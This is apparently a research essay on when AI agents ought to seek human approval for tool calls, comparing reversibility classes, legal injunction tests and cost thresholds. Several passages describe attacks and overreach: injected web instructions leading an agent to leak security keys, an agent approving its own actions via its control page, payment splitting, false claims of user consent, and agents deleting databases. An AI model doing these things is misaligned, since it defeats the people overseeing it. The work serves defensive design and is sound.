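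Reversing an agent's action doesn't always undo the damage. If an agent gives the wrong person access to a folder of salaries, an auditor who discovers this days later can take the access away, but by then the person may have read the files. Dayos reasons that mistakes in the largest group do no lasting damage because every action in it is reversible. It is right that the permission is reversible, but its reasoning leaves out the disclosure, which can't be undone.

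### Magentic-UI: three labels and a second model

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files for a user. Its developers give every type of action one of three labels:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The user must approve the action.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A separate language model decides whether to ask the user.
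- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling down a page. The agent goes ahead.

The middle label is necessary because a click can open a menu or buy a sofa. The separate model receives the proposed action and the history of the task. It then considers whether the action could

1. affect the user's safety or security;
2. cause irreversible changes, or changes that take complex steps to undo;
3. affect the integrity of data, privacy or the state of an important system; or
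4. affect other people in any impactful way.

If the answer to any of these is yes, or the model is unsure, it should ask the user.

Magentic-UI therefore has no definition of "irreversible" beyond the developers' labels, and the model's test is much broader than reversibility. Moving a colleague's meeting, for example, affects another person, but anyone can move it back. The examples in the model's instructions are hard to reconcile. Code that creates files the user hasn't approved should be sent to the user for approval, but harmless code that creates files should not. A capable model may handle these cases sensibly, but a designer can't predict from the instructions exactly what it will do.

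Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour each, on tasks that included ordering a pizza. Two preferred more permission requests than necessary, and four asked for a third option besides yes and no. Six thought the agent didn't need permission to put something in a shopping cart, but participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. These preferences about what needs approval fit reversibility and severity equally well, since a shopper can empty a cart and an unwanted item in it costs nothing.

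The team also attacked the prototype in 24 scenarios, including fake browser updates and web pages containing instructions aimed at AI agents. None of the attacks worked against the normal version. When the team switched off the safeguards, instructions on web pages could make the agent hand over private security keys. The agent could also log in to its own control page and approve its own actions, which defeats the purpose of requiring human approval.

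These tests provide little evidence of how well the labels work. The normal version also ran the agent in an isolated environment, used a fresh browser with no saved logins, and asked the user to approve each new plan, so any of these measures could have stopped an attack. The team did not report how often the labels or the second model correctly identified an irreversible action.

### POLAR: searching for a way back

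Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the second model's opinion with a search. Before the agent acts, their software looks for a sequence of tool calls that would undo what the agent is about to do. To make this possible, a person first goes through every tool that changes something and records how its effects could be undone. There are five possibilities:

- another tool exactly reverses the change;
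- the change can reverse itself as long as some condition holds;
- another tool makes up for the change at a known loss, such as a cancellation fee;
- the tool uses up something that nobody can replace, such as a single-use certificate; or
- the tool has an effect outside the system, such as an email to a customer.

When the agent proposes a call, POLAR reads the current state of the database and searches these records for a way back. If it finds a complete sequence of undo steps, it gives each step a score between 0 and 1. For an exact reversal, or a change that can reverse itself, the score is *w*, which stands for how confident the person was in the record. For a step that only makes up for the change, the score is

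*w* × (1 − loss)

Effects in the last two groups score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

Suppose the person is 95% confident that rebooking makes up for a cancelled flight, and puts the loss at 10%. The score is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, so POLAR allows the cancellation. If the loss were 20%, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block the cancellation.

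POLAR defines an action as irreversible if no recorded sequence of steps would undo it at an acceptable loss, which is more precise than the official guidance. But which actions meet this definition depends on numbers that someone has chosen. In one set of logged airline decisions where the search had found at least one candidate sequence, 37% had a candidate that passed at the threshold of 0.80, and all of them would have had one at 0.50.

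The score also combines two risks. A score of 0.80 could mean that the user will certainly lose a fifth of the value, or that the undo record has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. A person deciding whether to allow the call would want to know which. And because only the weakest step counts, ten steps that each lose 10% get the same score as one such step. An agent could therefore cause a large loss through calls that each pass, much as an agency could once divide a forest into ten harmless-looking timber sales.

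The team tested POLAR on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. Six language models, mostly small ones, each attempted 50 tasks three times for each business, with and without POLAR. With POLAR, the average reward for completing tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business.

POLAR helped weak agents most on the airline tasks, where four models' scores rose by between 0.11 and 0.18. It also did better on those tasks than the team's adaptation of an earlier method, in which a second model judges each call. But the two models that scored highest there without POLAR did worse with it. On the retail tasks, five of the six models did worse with POLAR, and one model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

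This may be because POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations at the retailer, which are what many customers contact a shop for. In the log of refused calls, the reason was that the records listed these actions as having effects outside the system. But an agent's inability to undo a refund is a poor reason to refuse a customer who asks for one.

Another test raises doubts about how much the search for reversals helps. Kang and colleagues reran the airline tasks with one model and let POLAR use only exact reversals. No airline tool has one, so POLAR refused nearly every call that would have changed anything. The average reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when POLAR could use all its records. Blocking nearly every change therefore helped this agent about as much as searching for reversals, perhaps because its changes were so often wrong. The reward measures completed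 tasks rather than harm prevented, and nobody checked whether the refused calls would have done damage.

As tested, POLAR refuses calls instead of asking a person about them. The team also built a version that asks, but it first checks the user's last three messages for words of consent, which include "ok" and "please". A customer who writes "please change my flight" could therefore approve a call that POLAR had just found no way to undo. The team reports no results for this version because its test records conflict.

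### Reversibility Classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites two precedents from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues taught programs to avoid states they could not reliably leave. Krakovna and colleagues later penalised programs for side effects that reduced the range of states they could still reach.

Waghmare and Sufi's own method sorts tool calls into five classes, each with a suggested rule for the agent.

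| Class | What it covers | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The exact prior state can come back | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Also covers changes to access, passwords, availability and physical things | Ask every time |
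| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction, or anything else that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without explicit permission |

R2 makes room for compensation, as the irreparable harm test does. R1 is much stricter. A call belongs there only if

1. a full record of the prior state exists, in a version history or a copy made beforehand;
2. whoever the agent is acting for can already write that state back without anyone else's help; and
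3. no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The accidents of 2025 and 2026 show why all three conditions matter. The Replit deletion probably met them, since Lemkin could restore the database himself with the rollback function. In the PocketOS case, copies of the data existed but only Railway could use them, so by these conditions the deletion was R3 at best. An email fails the last condition as soon as it arrives, even if the sender keeps a copy.

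The requirement that no outsider has seen the change also covers what Dayos's scoring left out. Waghmare and Sufi put access and password changes in R3, so an agent like Dayos's would have to ask for human approval.

Each tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and rules can then lower the class for narrower uses. For example, a file-editing tool may be R0 when the agent asks only for a preview. These rules have to identify something safe, because the absence of an obvious danger isn't enough. A database query that begins with "select" appears only to read data, but it can trigger a function that changes data.

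The software puts any tool it does not recognise in R4, unless the tool comes with usable hints from a trusted source. An organisation can lower an action's class if it records a reason, unless the action is a disclosure. It can also treat a change as R1 if it saves a copy and confirms that the copy exists before the agent acts. By default, the software asks a person about anything from R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the user's existing permissions.

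### How well do the classes work?

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft reversibility classes for 536 tools. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4, the irreversible class. Requiring approval only for irreversible calls would therefore still cover more than half of the tools that change something. The share of calls covered could differ, since agents use some tools far more than others.

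MCP lets a tool's maker attach hints about whether the tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, and whether it reaches outside systems. The standard warns designers not to rely on hints from a source they don't trust. The hints don't cover how to undo a change, who can undo it, what that would cost, or how long undoing it stays possible.

To measure the effect, Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 (about a quarter) got a different class from the hints than from the draft. For 61 of these, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval. Under the hints, 20 tools that need approval in the draft would run without it, and 41 that don't need approval in the draft would require it. Neither set of labels is known to be correct, so these figures measure disagreement, not errors. Some disagreement was unavoidable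 because no combination of hints converts to R2.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the drafts. Two lacked enough evidence for a rating. For the other 148, Sufi's rating matched the draft in 75 cases (51%), was higher in 67 and was lower in six. This is a weak check, because Sufi is a coauthor and mostly approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. The review also deliberately included every tool in the two smallest classes, R1 and R2, so the 51% does not measure the drafts' overall accuracy.

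In the review, Sufi kept only one of the draft's 31 R1 tools in that class and moved the other 30 up to classes where the agent would have to ask. R1 is the only class in which an agent changes something without asking, so mistakes there matter most. Sufi's assumptions often differed from those in the draft about whether an outsider might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. The conditions for R1 are fairly clear, but a tool's name and description don't contain the facts needed to apply them.

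Waghmare and Sufi also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of an agent, to see where a gate would have stopped it. The agent was doing ordinary work in 1,209 runs. In the other 949, someone had planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. The attackers achieved their goal in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the call responsible in 29 of those.

They compared their gate with a simple rule that requires approval before the agent writes or changes anything. Their gate has an extra rule about disclosure. Once the agent has read some data, any call that could send data out counts as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, because the requested address can contain stolen information.

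| Rule | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attacks stopped for approval, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before any write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes | 1,904 | 29 |
| Reversibility Classes, with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

The gate stopped all 29 attacks with only nine more requests. The last row shows that the improvement came from assuming that opening a web page can leak data, which can't be undone even though the agent seems only to be reading. Without that assumption, the five classes did almost exactly as well as the simple rule. On these tasks, sorting changes by how hard they are to undo neither caught more attacks nor saved people much reading, which Waghmare and Sufi had hoped it would.

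Saving copies of files did not help much either. When Waghmare and Sufi simulated copying each file before the agent added to it, the number of approval requests in harmless runs fell by one. Only one file change in those runs qualified, so copying might help more in other kinds of work.

The recordings all came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 29 attacks is a small sample. The recordings also can't show what would have happened if the gate had stopped the agent. The user might have approved the attacker's call, or refused a harmless one and left the task unfinished.

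### When an undo erases someone else's work

The classes depend on claims that a change can be undone, so Waghmare and Sufi tested some of those claims. Their results varied with details that are not included in the tool call. They typed drafts into web forms, then closed the tab and reopened it. The agent's command is "close tab" in every case, but plain text came back in Chromium and Firefox and not in Safari, unless the page itself had saved the draft. Text in a more elaborate editor that didn't save drafts was lost in all three browsers.

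An experiment with files exposed a problem with using saved copies to undo an agent's actions. Suppose an agent rewrites the first paragraph of a shared report, and the software saves a copy beforehand. An hour later, a colleague corrects the third paragraph. Then someone notices that the agent's edit was wrong. The saved copy is complete and anyone on the team can restore it, but doing so would also erase the colleague's correction.

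Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of doing so, each on four versions of a file:

- **Restore the saved copy.** This removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's correction, all four times.
- **Restore the copy only if nobody has touched the file since.** The software noticed the later change and stopped. The colleague's work survived, but so did the agent's mistake.
- **Merge the versions.** The software compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's correction all four times. When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, it stopped and left the file alone.

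The first method would have passed a check that compared the restored file with the original. The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table returned the database to its exact earlier state but also deleted that person's row. In Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, a command meant to undo the agent's latest change instead removed a colleague's later change from the project's current history and left the agent's in place.

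The experiments used small artificial files and made changes one after another rather than simultaneously, so they can't show how often an undo goes wrong in practice. They do show that a change can be reversible when the agent makes it and stop being reversible as soon as somebody builds on it. The decision to require approval comes before the tool call, when nobody knows who will edit the file later. This hardly matters for a private file, but for a shared one the designer needs to limit how long a saved copy is treated as making the change reversible, or make sure that the software checks for later changes before restoring the copy.

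An undo is also a tool call, and it can itself be irreversible. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, writing an old copy over a colleague's only version of a paragraph is permanent destruction (R4). An agent that offers to undo its own mistake should therefore save the current file first, or ask.

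## Which agent actions would the legal tests send to a human?

Waghmare and Sufi's classes sort actions by how hard they are to undo, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). A judge would also ask who would bear the loss, whether anyone could compensate for it, and how likely it is. An official reviewing a mine would ask which step gives away the power to refuse the project. The questions below combine the legal and environmental tests and are written for a single tool call. No court or software company uses them in this form.

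1. What state or right would the action affect, and whose is it?
2. Who could restore it, and by when?
3. If nobody could, would compensation be enough, and is someone able to pay it?
4. What evidence supports these answers?
5. What would a delay cost?
6. Is this the commitment point, after which nobody can freely change the decision?

The questions assume that the agent has permission to act. If the user has already said no, as Lemkin had, the answers don't matter.

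Suppose a woman asks an agent to clear her Thursday afternoon, and the agent finds an appointment with a heart specialist who has a three-month waiting list. Cancelling would affect her place in the queue, or her father's if she is managing his calendar. The clinic could give the slot back only until it offered it to someone else, and a refunded deposit would not make up for three months without treatment. The agent can check the waiting time and the cancellation rules on the clinic's website. It is Monday, so waiting for her answer would do almost no harm. The agent should therefore treat the cancellation as a commitment point and ask her about it, but it can move her other Thursday meetings while it waits.

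An approval gate should probably depart from the courts on the fourth question. A plaintiff has to prove that irreparable harm is likely, because an injunction may restrain an innocent defendant for months. A needless approval request does far less harm, so it makes sense to require proof that an action is reversible, much as Preston put the burden on the developer. The agent would act alone only if it had evidence, such as a backup that someone has successfully restored. An opinion that the action looks safe is weaker evidence. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged the risk of 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

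### Eight actions, three tests

The table assumes in each case that the action would be a mistake, and compares three rules for when the agent must ask:

- **Undo test.** Ask unless the user could put things back without anyone else's cooperation.
- **Court test.** Ask if the mistake would probably cause harm that a later payment or order could not put right.
- **Environmental test.** Ask if there is a credible threat of serious or lasting damage that nobody has ruled out, or if the action gives up an important choice before anyone has studied the consequences. Trivial permanent losses don't count.

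No court has ruled on these actions, so the verdicts are judgements by analogy, and a small change in the facts can reverse them.

| Action | Who could restore things? | Would compensation do? | Undo test | Court test | Environmental test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file with a tested version history | The user, in seconds | Nobody would need it | Act | Act | Act |
| Drop a live database with untested backups | The user, probably within hours | Insurance covers downtime, but nothing replaces lost records | Act | Act | Ask |
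| Email a client a delivery date | Nobody, though a correction can follow | Yes, the company can pay for a missed delivery | Ask | Act | Act |
| Publish a secret formula | Nobody | No, the lost advantage has no clear price | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Pay a regular supplier's $900 invoice | The supplier, within days | Yes, by refund or credit | Ask | Act | Act |
| Give a contractor access to a folder of salaries | The user can end the access, but nobody can erase what the contractor has read | No, the employees' privacy has no price | Act | Ask | Ask |
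| Sign a three-year contract with no right to cancel | Nobody, unless the other side agrees | Yes, but nobody owes it | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Cancel a specialist appointment | The clinic, until someone takes the slot | No, money does not replace treatment | Ask | Ask | Ask |

The undo test is too strict for the email and the invoice. A judge would not call either mistake irreparable, because the company can correct a wrong date and the supplier can return a double payment. But if the invoice came from a company that nobody had paid before, the court test would require approval too, because the sender might be a fraudster who would disappear with the money. Common advice to developers resembles the undo test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires explicit confirmation before irreversible actions, such as sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. A gate that followed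 those examples literally would also stop the agent at the database, even if there were backups.

The undo test is too lax for the salary folder because, like Dayos's scoring, it covers only the permission. Asking the first question on the list reveals the mistake, because the action also affects the employees' privacy.

The court and environmental tests give different answers only for the database. The court test would not require approval, because *Winter* requires irreparable harm to be likely and backups usually work. The environmental test would require it, because the threat is serious and nobody has ruled it out. The environmental test's answer seems better here, since someone could remove most of the doubt by restoring the backup to a spare machine, while courts usually have no such easy check.

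All three tests would send the contract to a human, for different reasons. The user can't withdraw without the other side's agreement. The loss would only be money, but the user couldn't recover it, because the other side owes no refund on a valid contract. As with the oil leases, nothing visible changes on the day of signing, but the user loses the power to refuse.

### When is asking worth it?

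None of the three tests includes the price of a reviewer's attention. Let *p* be the chance that the action is a mistake, *H* the loss that nobody could recover, *r* the chance that the reviewer would catch the mistake, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. If it asks, the reviewer still misses some mistakes, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*. Asking is cheaper when

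*p* × *H* × *r* > *c*

This is the earlier calculation about interrupting an engineer, except that it counts only losses that can't be recovered, as Posner's formula for injunctions does. *H* includes repair time and downtime that nobody will reimburse, but not anything a refund or an insurer would return.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dropping the database has a 0.5% chance of being a mistake, the unrecoverable loss would be $200,000, a reviewer would catch 60% of such mistakes, and asking costs $5. Asking would prevent an expected loss of 0.005 × $200,000 × 0.6 = $600, far more than the $5 it costs, so the agent should ask. If sending the email has a 2% chance of being a mistake but the loss would be only $40, asking would prevent an expected loss of 0.02 × $40 × 0.6 = $0.48, so the agent should send it without asking.

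Neither decision requires precise figures. The answer for the database would be the same if the $600 estimate were a hundred times too high, and the answer for the email would be the same if its estimate were ten times too low. Precision matters for actions between these two. At the email's error and detection rates, asking for approval becomes worthwhile when a mistake would cost about $417.

Similar rules already exist for deciding when to check a machine's answers. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes a standard one, the cost-loss model, which assumes that review always prevents the loss from a wrong answer. Under this model, an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing if review costs 20% of the loss, but not if it costs 40%.

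*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) studies software that reads bank statements and invoices, and it accounts for errors that remain after human review. If 1% of entries are still wrong after review, but the software alone gets only 0.5% wrong, review does harm even when it is free. Kolt cites other scholars on the same difficulty, that people are poor monitors of systems built to outperform them.

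#### Where the numbers could come from

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, provides some evidence about *r*. In the study, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of 18 actions during an agent's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, and people blocked 59.6% of those. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. The blocking rate varied widely by action. About 79% refused to let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% stopped it from phoning the airport, perhaps because many found the call helpful.

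A real reviewer would probably catch fewer mistakes. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, whereas someone reviewing database deletions, of which 0.5% were mistakes, would see about 199 correct requests for each mistake. If *r* fell to 0.06, the database figure would drop from $600 to $60, and asking would still be worthwhile.

People in the study also refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. The threshold above has no separate term for these wrongful refusals, so the designer has to include their cost in *c*. If a wrongful refusal costs $50, a 6% chance of one adds about $3 to the cost of each request.

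A team can't set *p* at zero just because an agent has never made a particular mistake. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a team needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. The same calculation gives about 598 cases for the 0.5% rate in the database example. Few companies drop that many databases, and nearly identical jobs don't each count as an independent case.

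The figure also has to come from the agent that will do the work. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot repairing a fault can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. Under the paper's assumed costs, a robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, and one that is right 80% of the time should go ahead. A designer who assumed the first robot was as accurate as the second would wrongly let it go ahead.

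Asking for approval costs more when reviewers are busy, because each minute spent on one request delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of this delay to the cost of the reviewer's time. A gate could therefore let more small actions through without approval at busy times. It should still hold the database deletion for approval, since asking would be worthwhile at any cost below $600.

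### When waiting does the damage

The threshold so far assumes that the action will still be available when the reviewer answers. Let *D* be the unrecoverable loss that the wait would cause if the action is right. Delaying a wrong action does no such harm, so *D* counts only with probability 1 − *p*, and the agent should ask when

*p* × *H* × *r* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *D*

This extension is a synthesis too. Like Posner's formula, it sets the cost of wrongly going ahead against the cost of wrongly holding back.

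Suppose an agent that guards an online shop notices at 3 a.m. what looks like a thief copying customer records. It could disconnect the server, but nobody will answer a request for approval for half an hour. There is a 20% chance of a false alarm, in which case disconnecting would lose $3,000 in orders. If the theft is real, waiting would cost $50,000. With *r* at 0.6 and *c* at $5, the left side is 0.2 × $3,000 × 0.6, or $360. Without *D*, the right side is only $5, so the agent should ask. With *D*, the right side is $5 + 0.8 × $50,000, or $40,005, so the agent should disconnect the server and then wake someone.

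For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises that software should refuse an action if the reviewer doesn't respond in time. That would give the wrong result here, because waiting is irreversible and refusing would lose the chance to act. The forest official whose developer would leave for good was in the same position. The advice is sound for destructive changes, which a reviewer can still approve later.

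In an emergency, an agent should take the step that a person can most easily reverse. For example, it should disconnect a server rather than wipe it, because the owner can reconnect it later. Similarly, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order quickly on one side's evidence, but the order lasts only a few days.

Agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, also has an exception for emergencies. Kolt explains that an agent usually needs the consent of the person it works for (the principal) before handing work to a subagent, but may go ahead without it if the agent can't reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. But an AI agent would often estimate *D* itself, so a designer would do better to list the permitted emergency steps in advance than to let the agent declare an emergency.

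Most delays are less serious. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information itself or ask a person who isn't always available. The model penalizes the agent for asking and for each period of waiting. In one example, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less. If the penalty is 8 units, it should ask only after three failed searches. It can also keep searching after it has asked. For approvals, this suggests that an agent should check the backups before it asks anyone about the database, and should send its request well before the deletion is due, so that it can do other work in the meantime.

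### Which step to stop

An agent can cause an irreversible result through steps that each look harmless. Suppose it is allowed to edit files in a private folder and to share folders with clients. It copies the secret formula into a project folder, which is reversible, and later shares that folder, which would usually be fine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions individually can't catch this, and that reviewers can find it in a log only if they are willing to reconstruct what happened. It proposes showing the reviewer what the user originally wanted, the exact action and the combined consequence of the steps.

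In the threshold, *H* for the last step therefore has to be the whole loss. A designer who counts only the harm that sharing a folder usually causes would repeat the Forest Service's mistake of studying the road without the logging.

Sometimes an agent's inaction creates the commitment, so there is no tool call to stop. If the three-year contract could be cancelled within 30 days, signing it would be reversible under all three tests. The commitment point would be the end of the thirtieth day, when the right to cancel expires unused. A gate that pauses actions would never trigger an approval request, so the software would have to schedule one, perhaps for day 25.

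### What a judge has and a reviewer lacks

A judge deciding whether to grant an order usually hears from both sides, and each has a reason to expose the other's weak evidence. The hearing may be days or weeks away, and the judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review. A person asked to approve an agent's action gets one account, usually from the agent itself, and has seconds to respond.

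That account may contain very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of the command's effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains.

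A human agent has a legal duty to tell the principal facts that the principal would want to know. Kolt doubts that this duty transfers easily to software, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports that accurately. It seems safer to get the facts from a source other than the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that requests should show how recoverable an action is. For the database, separate software could report that the latest backup is from 2 a.m. and that nobody has tested a restore. That one line would answer the second and fourth questions, but there would still be no opponent to argue that the deletion is unnecessary.

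A judge can also change an order later. Similarly, a reviewer can refuse a tool call and allow it an hour later, but can't undo an irreversible call after approving it and letting it run. This is a reason to refuse unclear requests, as long as waiting would do little harm.

#### People who are not asked

The employees whose salaries are in the folder have no say in the decision to share it. Courts have a milder version of this problem. Bray warns that judges tend to consider harm to the parties and overlook harm to everyone else, and that the parties usually write the arguments about the public interest. Kolt similarly criticizes efforts to build agents that faithfully serve a single user, because such an agent can still harm other people.

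The threshold has the same bias if the user supplies *H*. Suppose a mistake has a 2% chance of happening and would do $1,000 of unrecoverable harm, of which the user would bear $300. With *r* at 0.6, the full harm gives $12, which is more than the $5 cost of asking. The user's share gives $3.60, so a user who counts only that share would let the agent act without asking.

Organisations have the same incentive. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models how much human checking ability an organisation keeps in reserve for when its normal checking is interrupted. In its numerical example, an organisation that bears all the harm from errors would catch 50% of them when an interruption begins, while one that bears 30% of the harm would catch 23%.

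A designer can count other people's losses in *H* and prevent users from lowering it. Whose right is at stake can also determine who should receive the approval request. For the salary folder, that is whoever is responsible for payroll data, who may not be the person who started the agent.

#### Large harms that someone can undo

Suppose an agent wrongly suspends 40,000 customers' accounts one morning, and an engineer restores them all at lunchtime. The agent would not need approval under the undo test. It might not need approval under the court test either, if the company could compensate the customers for the lost morning. *H* would be small for the same reason. Most managers would still want to approve such an action before the agent took it.

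The environmental test would send this action to a human because it covers "serious or irreversible" damage, so serious damage is enough even if it can be reversed. Huang and Zhou's approval pattern considers possible damage separately from reversibility, and the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also requires approval when an action exceeds a spending limit or the agent isn't confident enough of success. A limit on the number of customers affected would work the same way. It is cruder than the threshold, but it doesn't depend on anyone's confidence that the undo will work.

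### Who answers for the action?

Kolt draws principles from agency law but does not claim that it applies directly to AI agents. Under the American rules he cites, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful act if the act was within the authority the principal gave, or if the principal later ratified it. A principal is also liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent.

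By analogy, a user who approves a clearly described deletion has authorised it and should expect to be held responsible for it. The case is weaker against a user who approved a setup script after seeing only its name, because clicking "allow" is evidence that they accepted the action but doesn't prove that they had a fair chance to understand it. The negligence may then lie with the company that designed the request.

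Several companies usually help build and run an agent, so Kolt suggests considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the Replit case, both criteria suggest holding the company responsible rather than Lemkin. Responsibility for the PocketOS deletion is harder to assign, because Railway could have delayed it by 48 hours, but someone had also left a powerful access token in a file where the agent could find it.

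Basing liability on a company's ability to prevent harm also avoids a bad incentive. Kolt warns that if liability depended on how much control a company actually exercised, a company could escape it by exercising less. It might leave out an approval gate and then argue that the agent had acted on its own. Kolt also questions the rule that limits liability to foreseeable harm, because agents behave so unpredictably that a company could call almost any accident unforeseeable.

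The threshold also depends on who is responsible for the action, because the third question is whether someone is able to pay. If the agent's provider guaranteed $150,000 of the $200,000 database loss, the user's *H* would fall to $50,000 and the expected benefit of asking would fall from $600 to $150, still well above $5. The provider would then have a strong reason to build in a recovery period. But the guarantee would not restore the lost records, so a designer who counts everyone's losses should leave *H* at $200,000.

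## How would vagueness and abuse carry over to approval rules?

The worst abuses of the irreparable harm standard came from people who could give a judge a phrase instead of evidence. An approval rule gives several parties a similar opportunity. The tool's maker describes what the tool does, the agent describes what it is about to do, the user writes standing permissions, and the agent's vendor decides when the agent has to ask. Any of them may sometimes gain from a wrong decision about whether an action needs approval.

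### Vague terms

Reviewers and tool makers already classify the same actions differently, but how much they disagree seems to depend on the question. Among reviewers who judged the risk of agent actions, agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. When Yan had three people label 120 tools by what each could do, such as delete, send or spend, agreement was 0.88 on a similar scale. The studies used different material, so the gap is only weak evidence that the question made the difference. But it is consistent with Congress's decision in 1932 to add narrow factual questions to the general one about irreparable injury.

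Yan's labellers saw only the makers' descriptions, so they could agree only on what the tools were supposed to do. A language model reading the same descriptions was less consistent. Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and five of the tools got different action labels on different runs. In a simulation of a user who had banned one kind of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked. Sending uncertain labels to a person lowered this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

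A rule that lists harms precisely can still be vague about what counts as consent. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has consented to some changes, but probably not to overwriting the project's shared history.

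### Labels from interested parties

A tool's maker wants people to use it without interruptions, and can attach hints that it is harmless. There is good evidence that labels can be wrong without any bad intent. Waghmare and Sufi had a draft label that treated saving changes in Git as fully restorable, but then found that the documented way of undoing it did not restore an unfinished merge of two versions. Evidence of deliberate mislabelling is much weaker. Yan did not test misleading descriptions, and the disagreement between makers' hints and Waghmare and Sufi's labels is not evidence of anyone's motives.

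A vendor could also do the opposite and treat every action as irreversible, asking for approval each time so that the user has approved whatever goes wrong. This would resemble the contract clause that calls every breach irreparable. None of these studies documents a vendor doing this on purpose, but vendors have an incentive to, because an approval is evidence that the user accepted the action. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users already bear almost all the burden of oversight, and that companies tell them to double-check an agent's work but give them few means of doing so.

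Users also write labels that are too generous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice allows almost anything. About 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this kind. They presumably wanted to get on with their work and may not have realised how much they had allowed.

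Labels can also come from the agent's own account. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of attacks on approval systems, included a case in which the agent claimed that the user had asked it to store something in its memory. The attack succeeded against every version of the system because the policy allowed such changes without approval. Anthropic's automated reviewer receives only the user's messages and the tool calls, not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for an exception. But without them, the reviewer sometimes can't determine where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it wants to cancel.

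### Splitting

The Forest Service chose to study its logging road without studying the logging. An agent already completes nearly every task in small steps, so a rule applied to one step at a time will miss some of their combined results even when nobody is trying to evade it.

If payments above $500 need approval, an agent could send a stranger $4,900 in ten payments of $490 without needing any. With money, the remedy is fairly simple, because the system can add up payments over a period and limit the total. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, splitting a payment always worked without such a limit and never worked with one.

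Other harms are harder to add up. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks normal on its own.

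The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each group of 20 saw a different display.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
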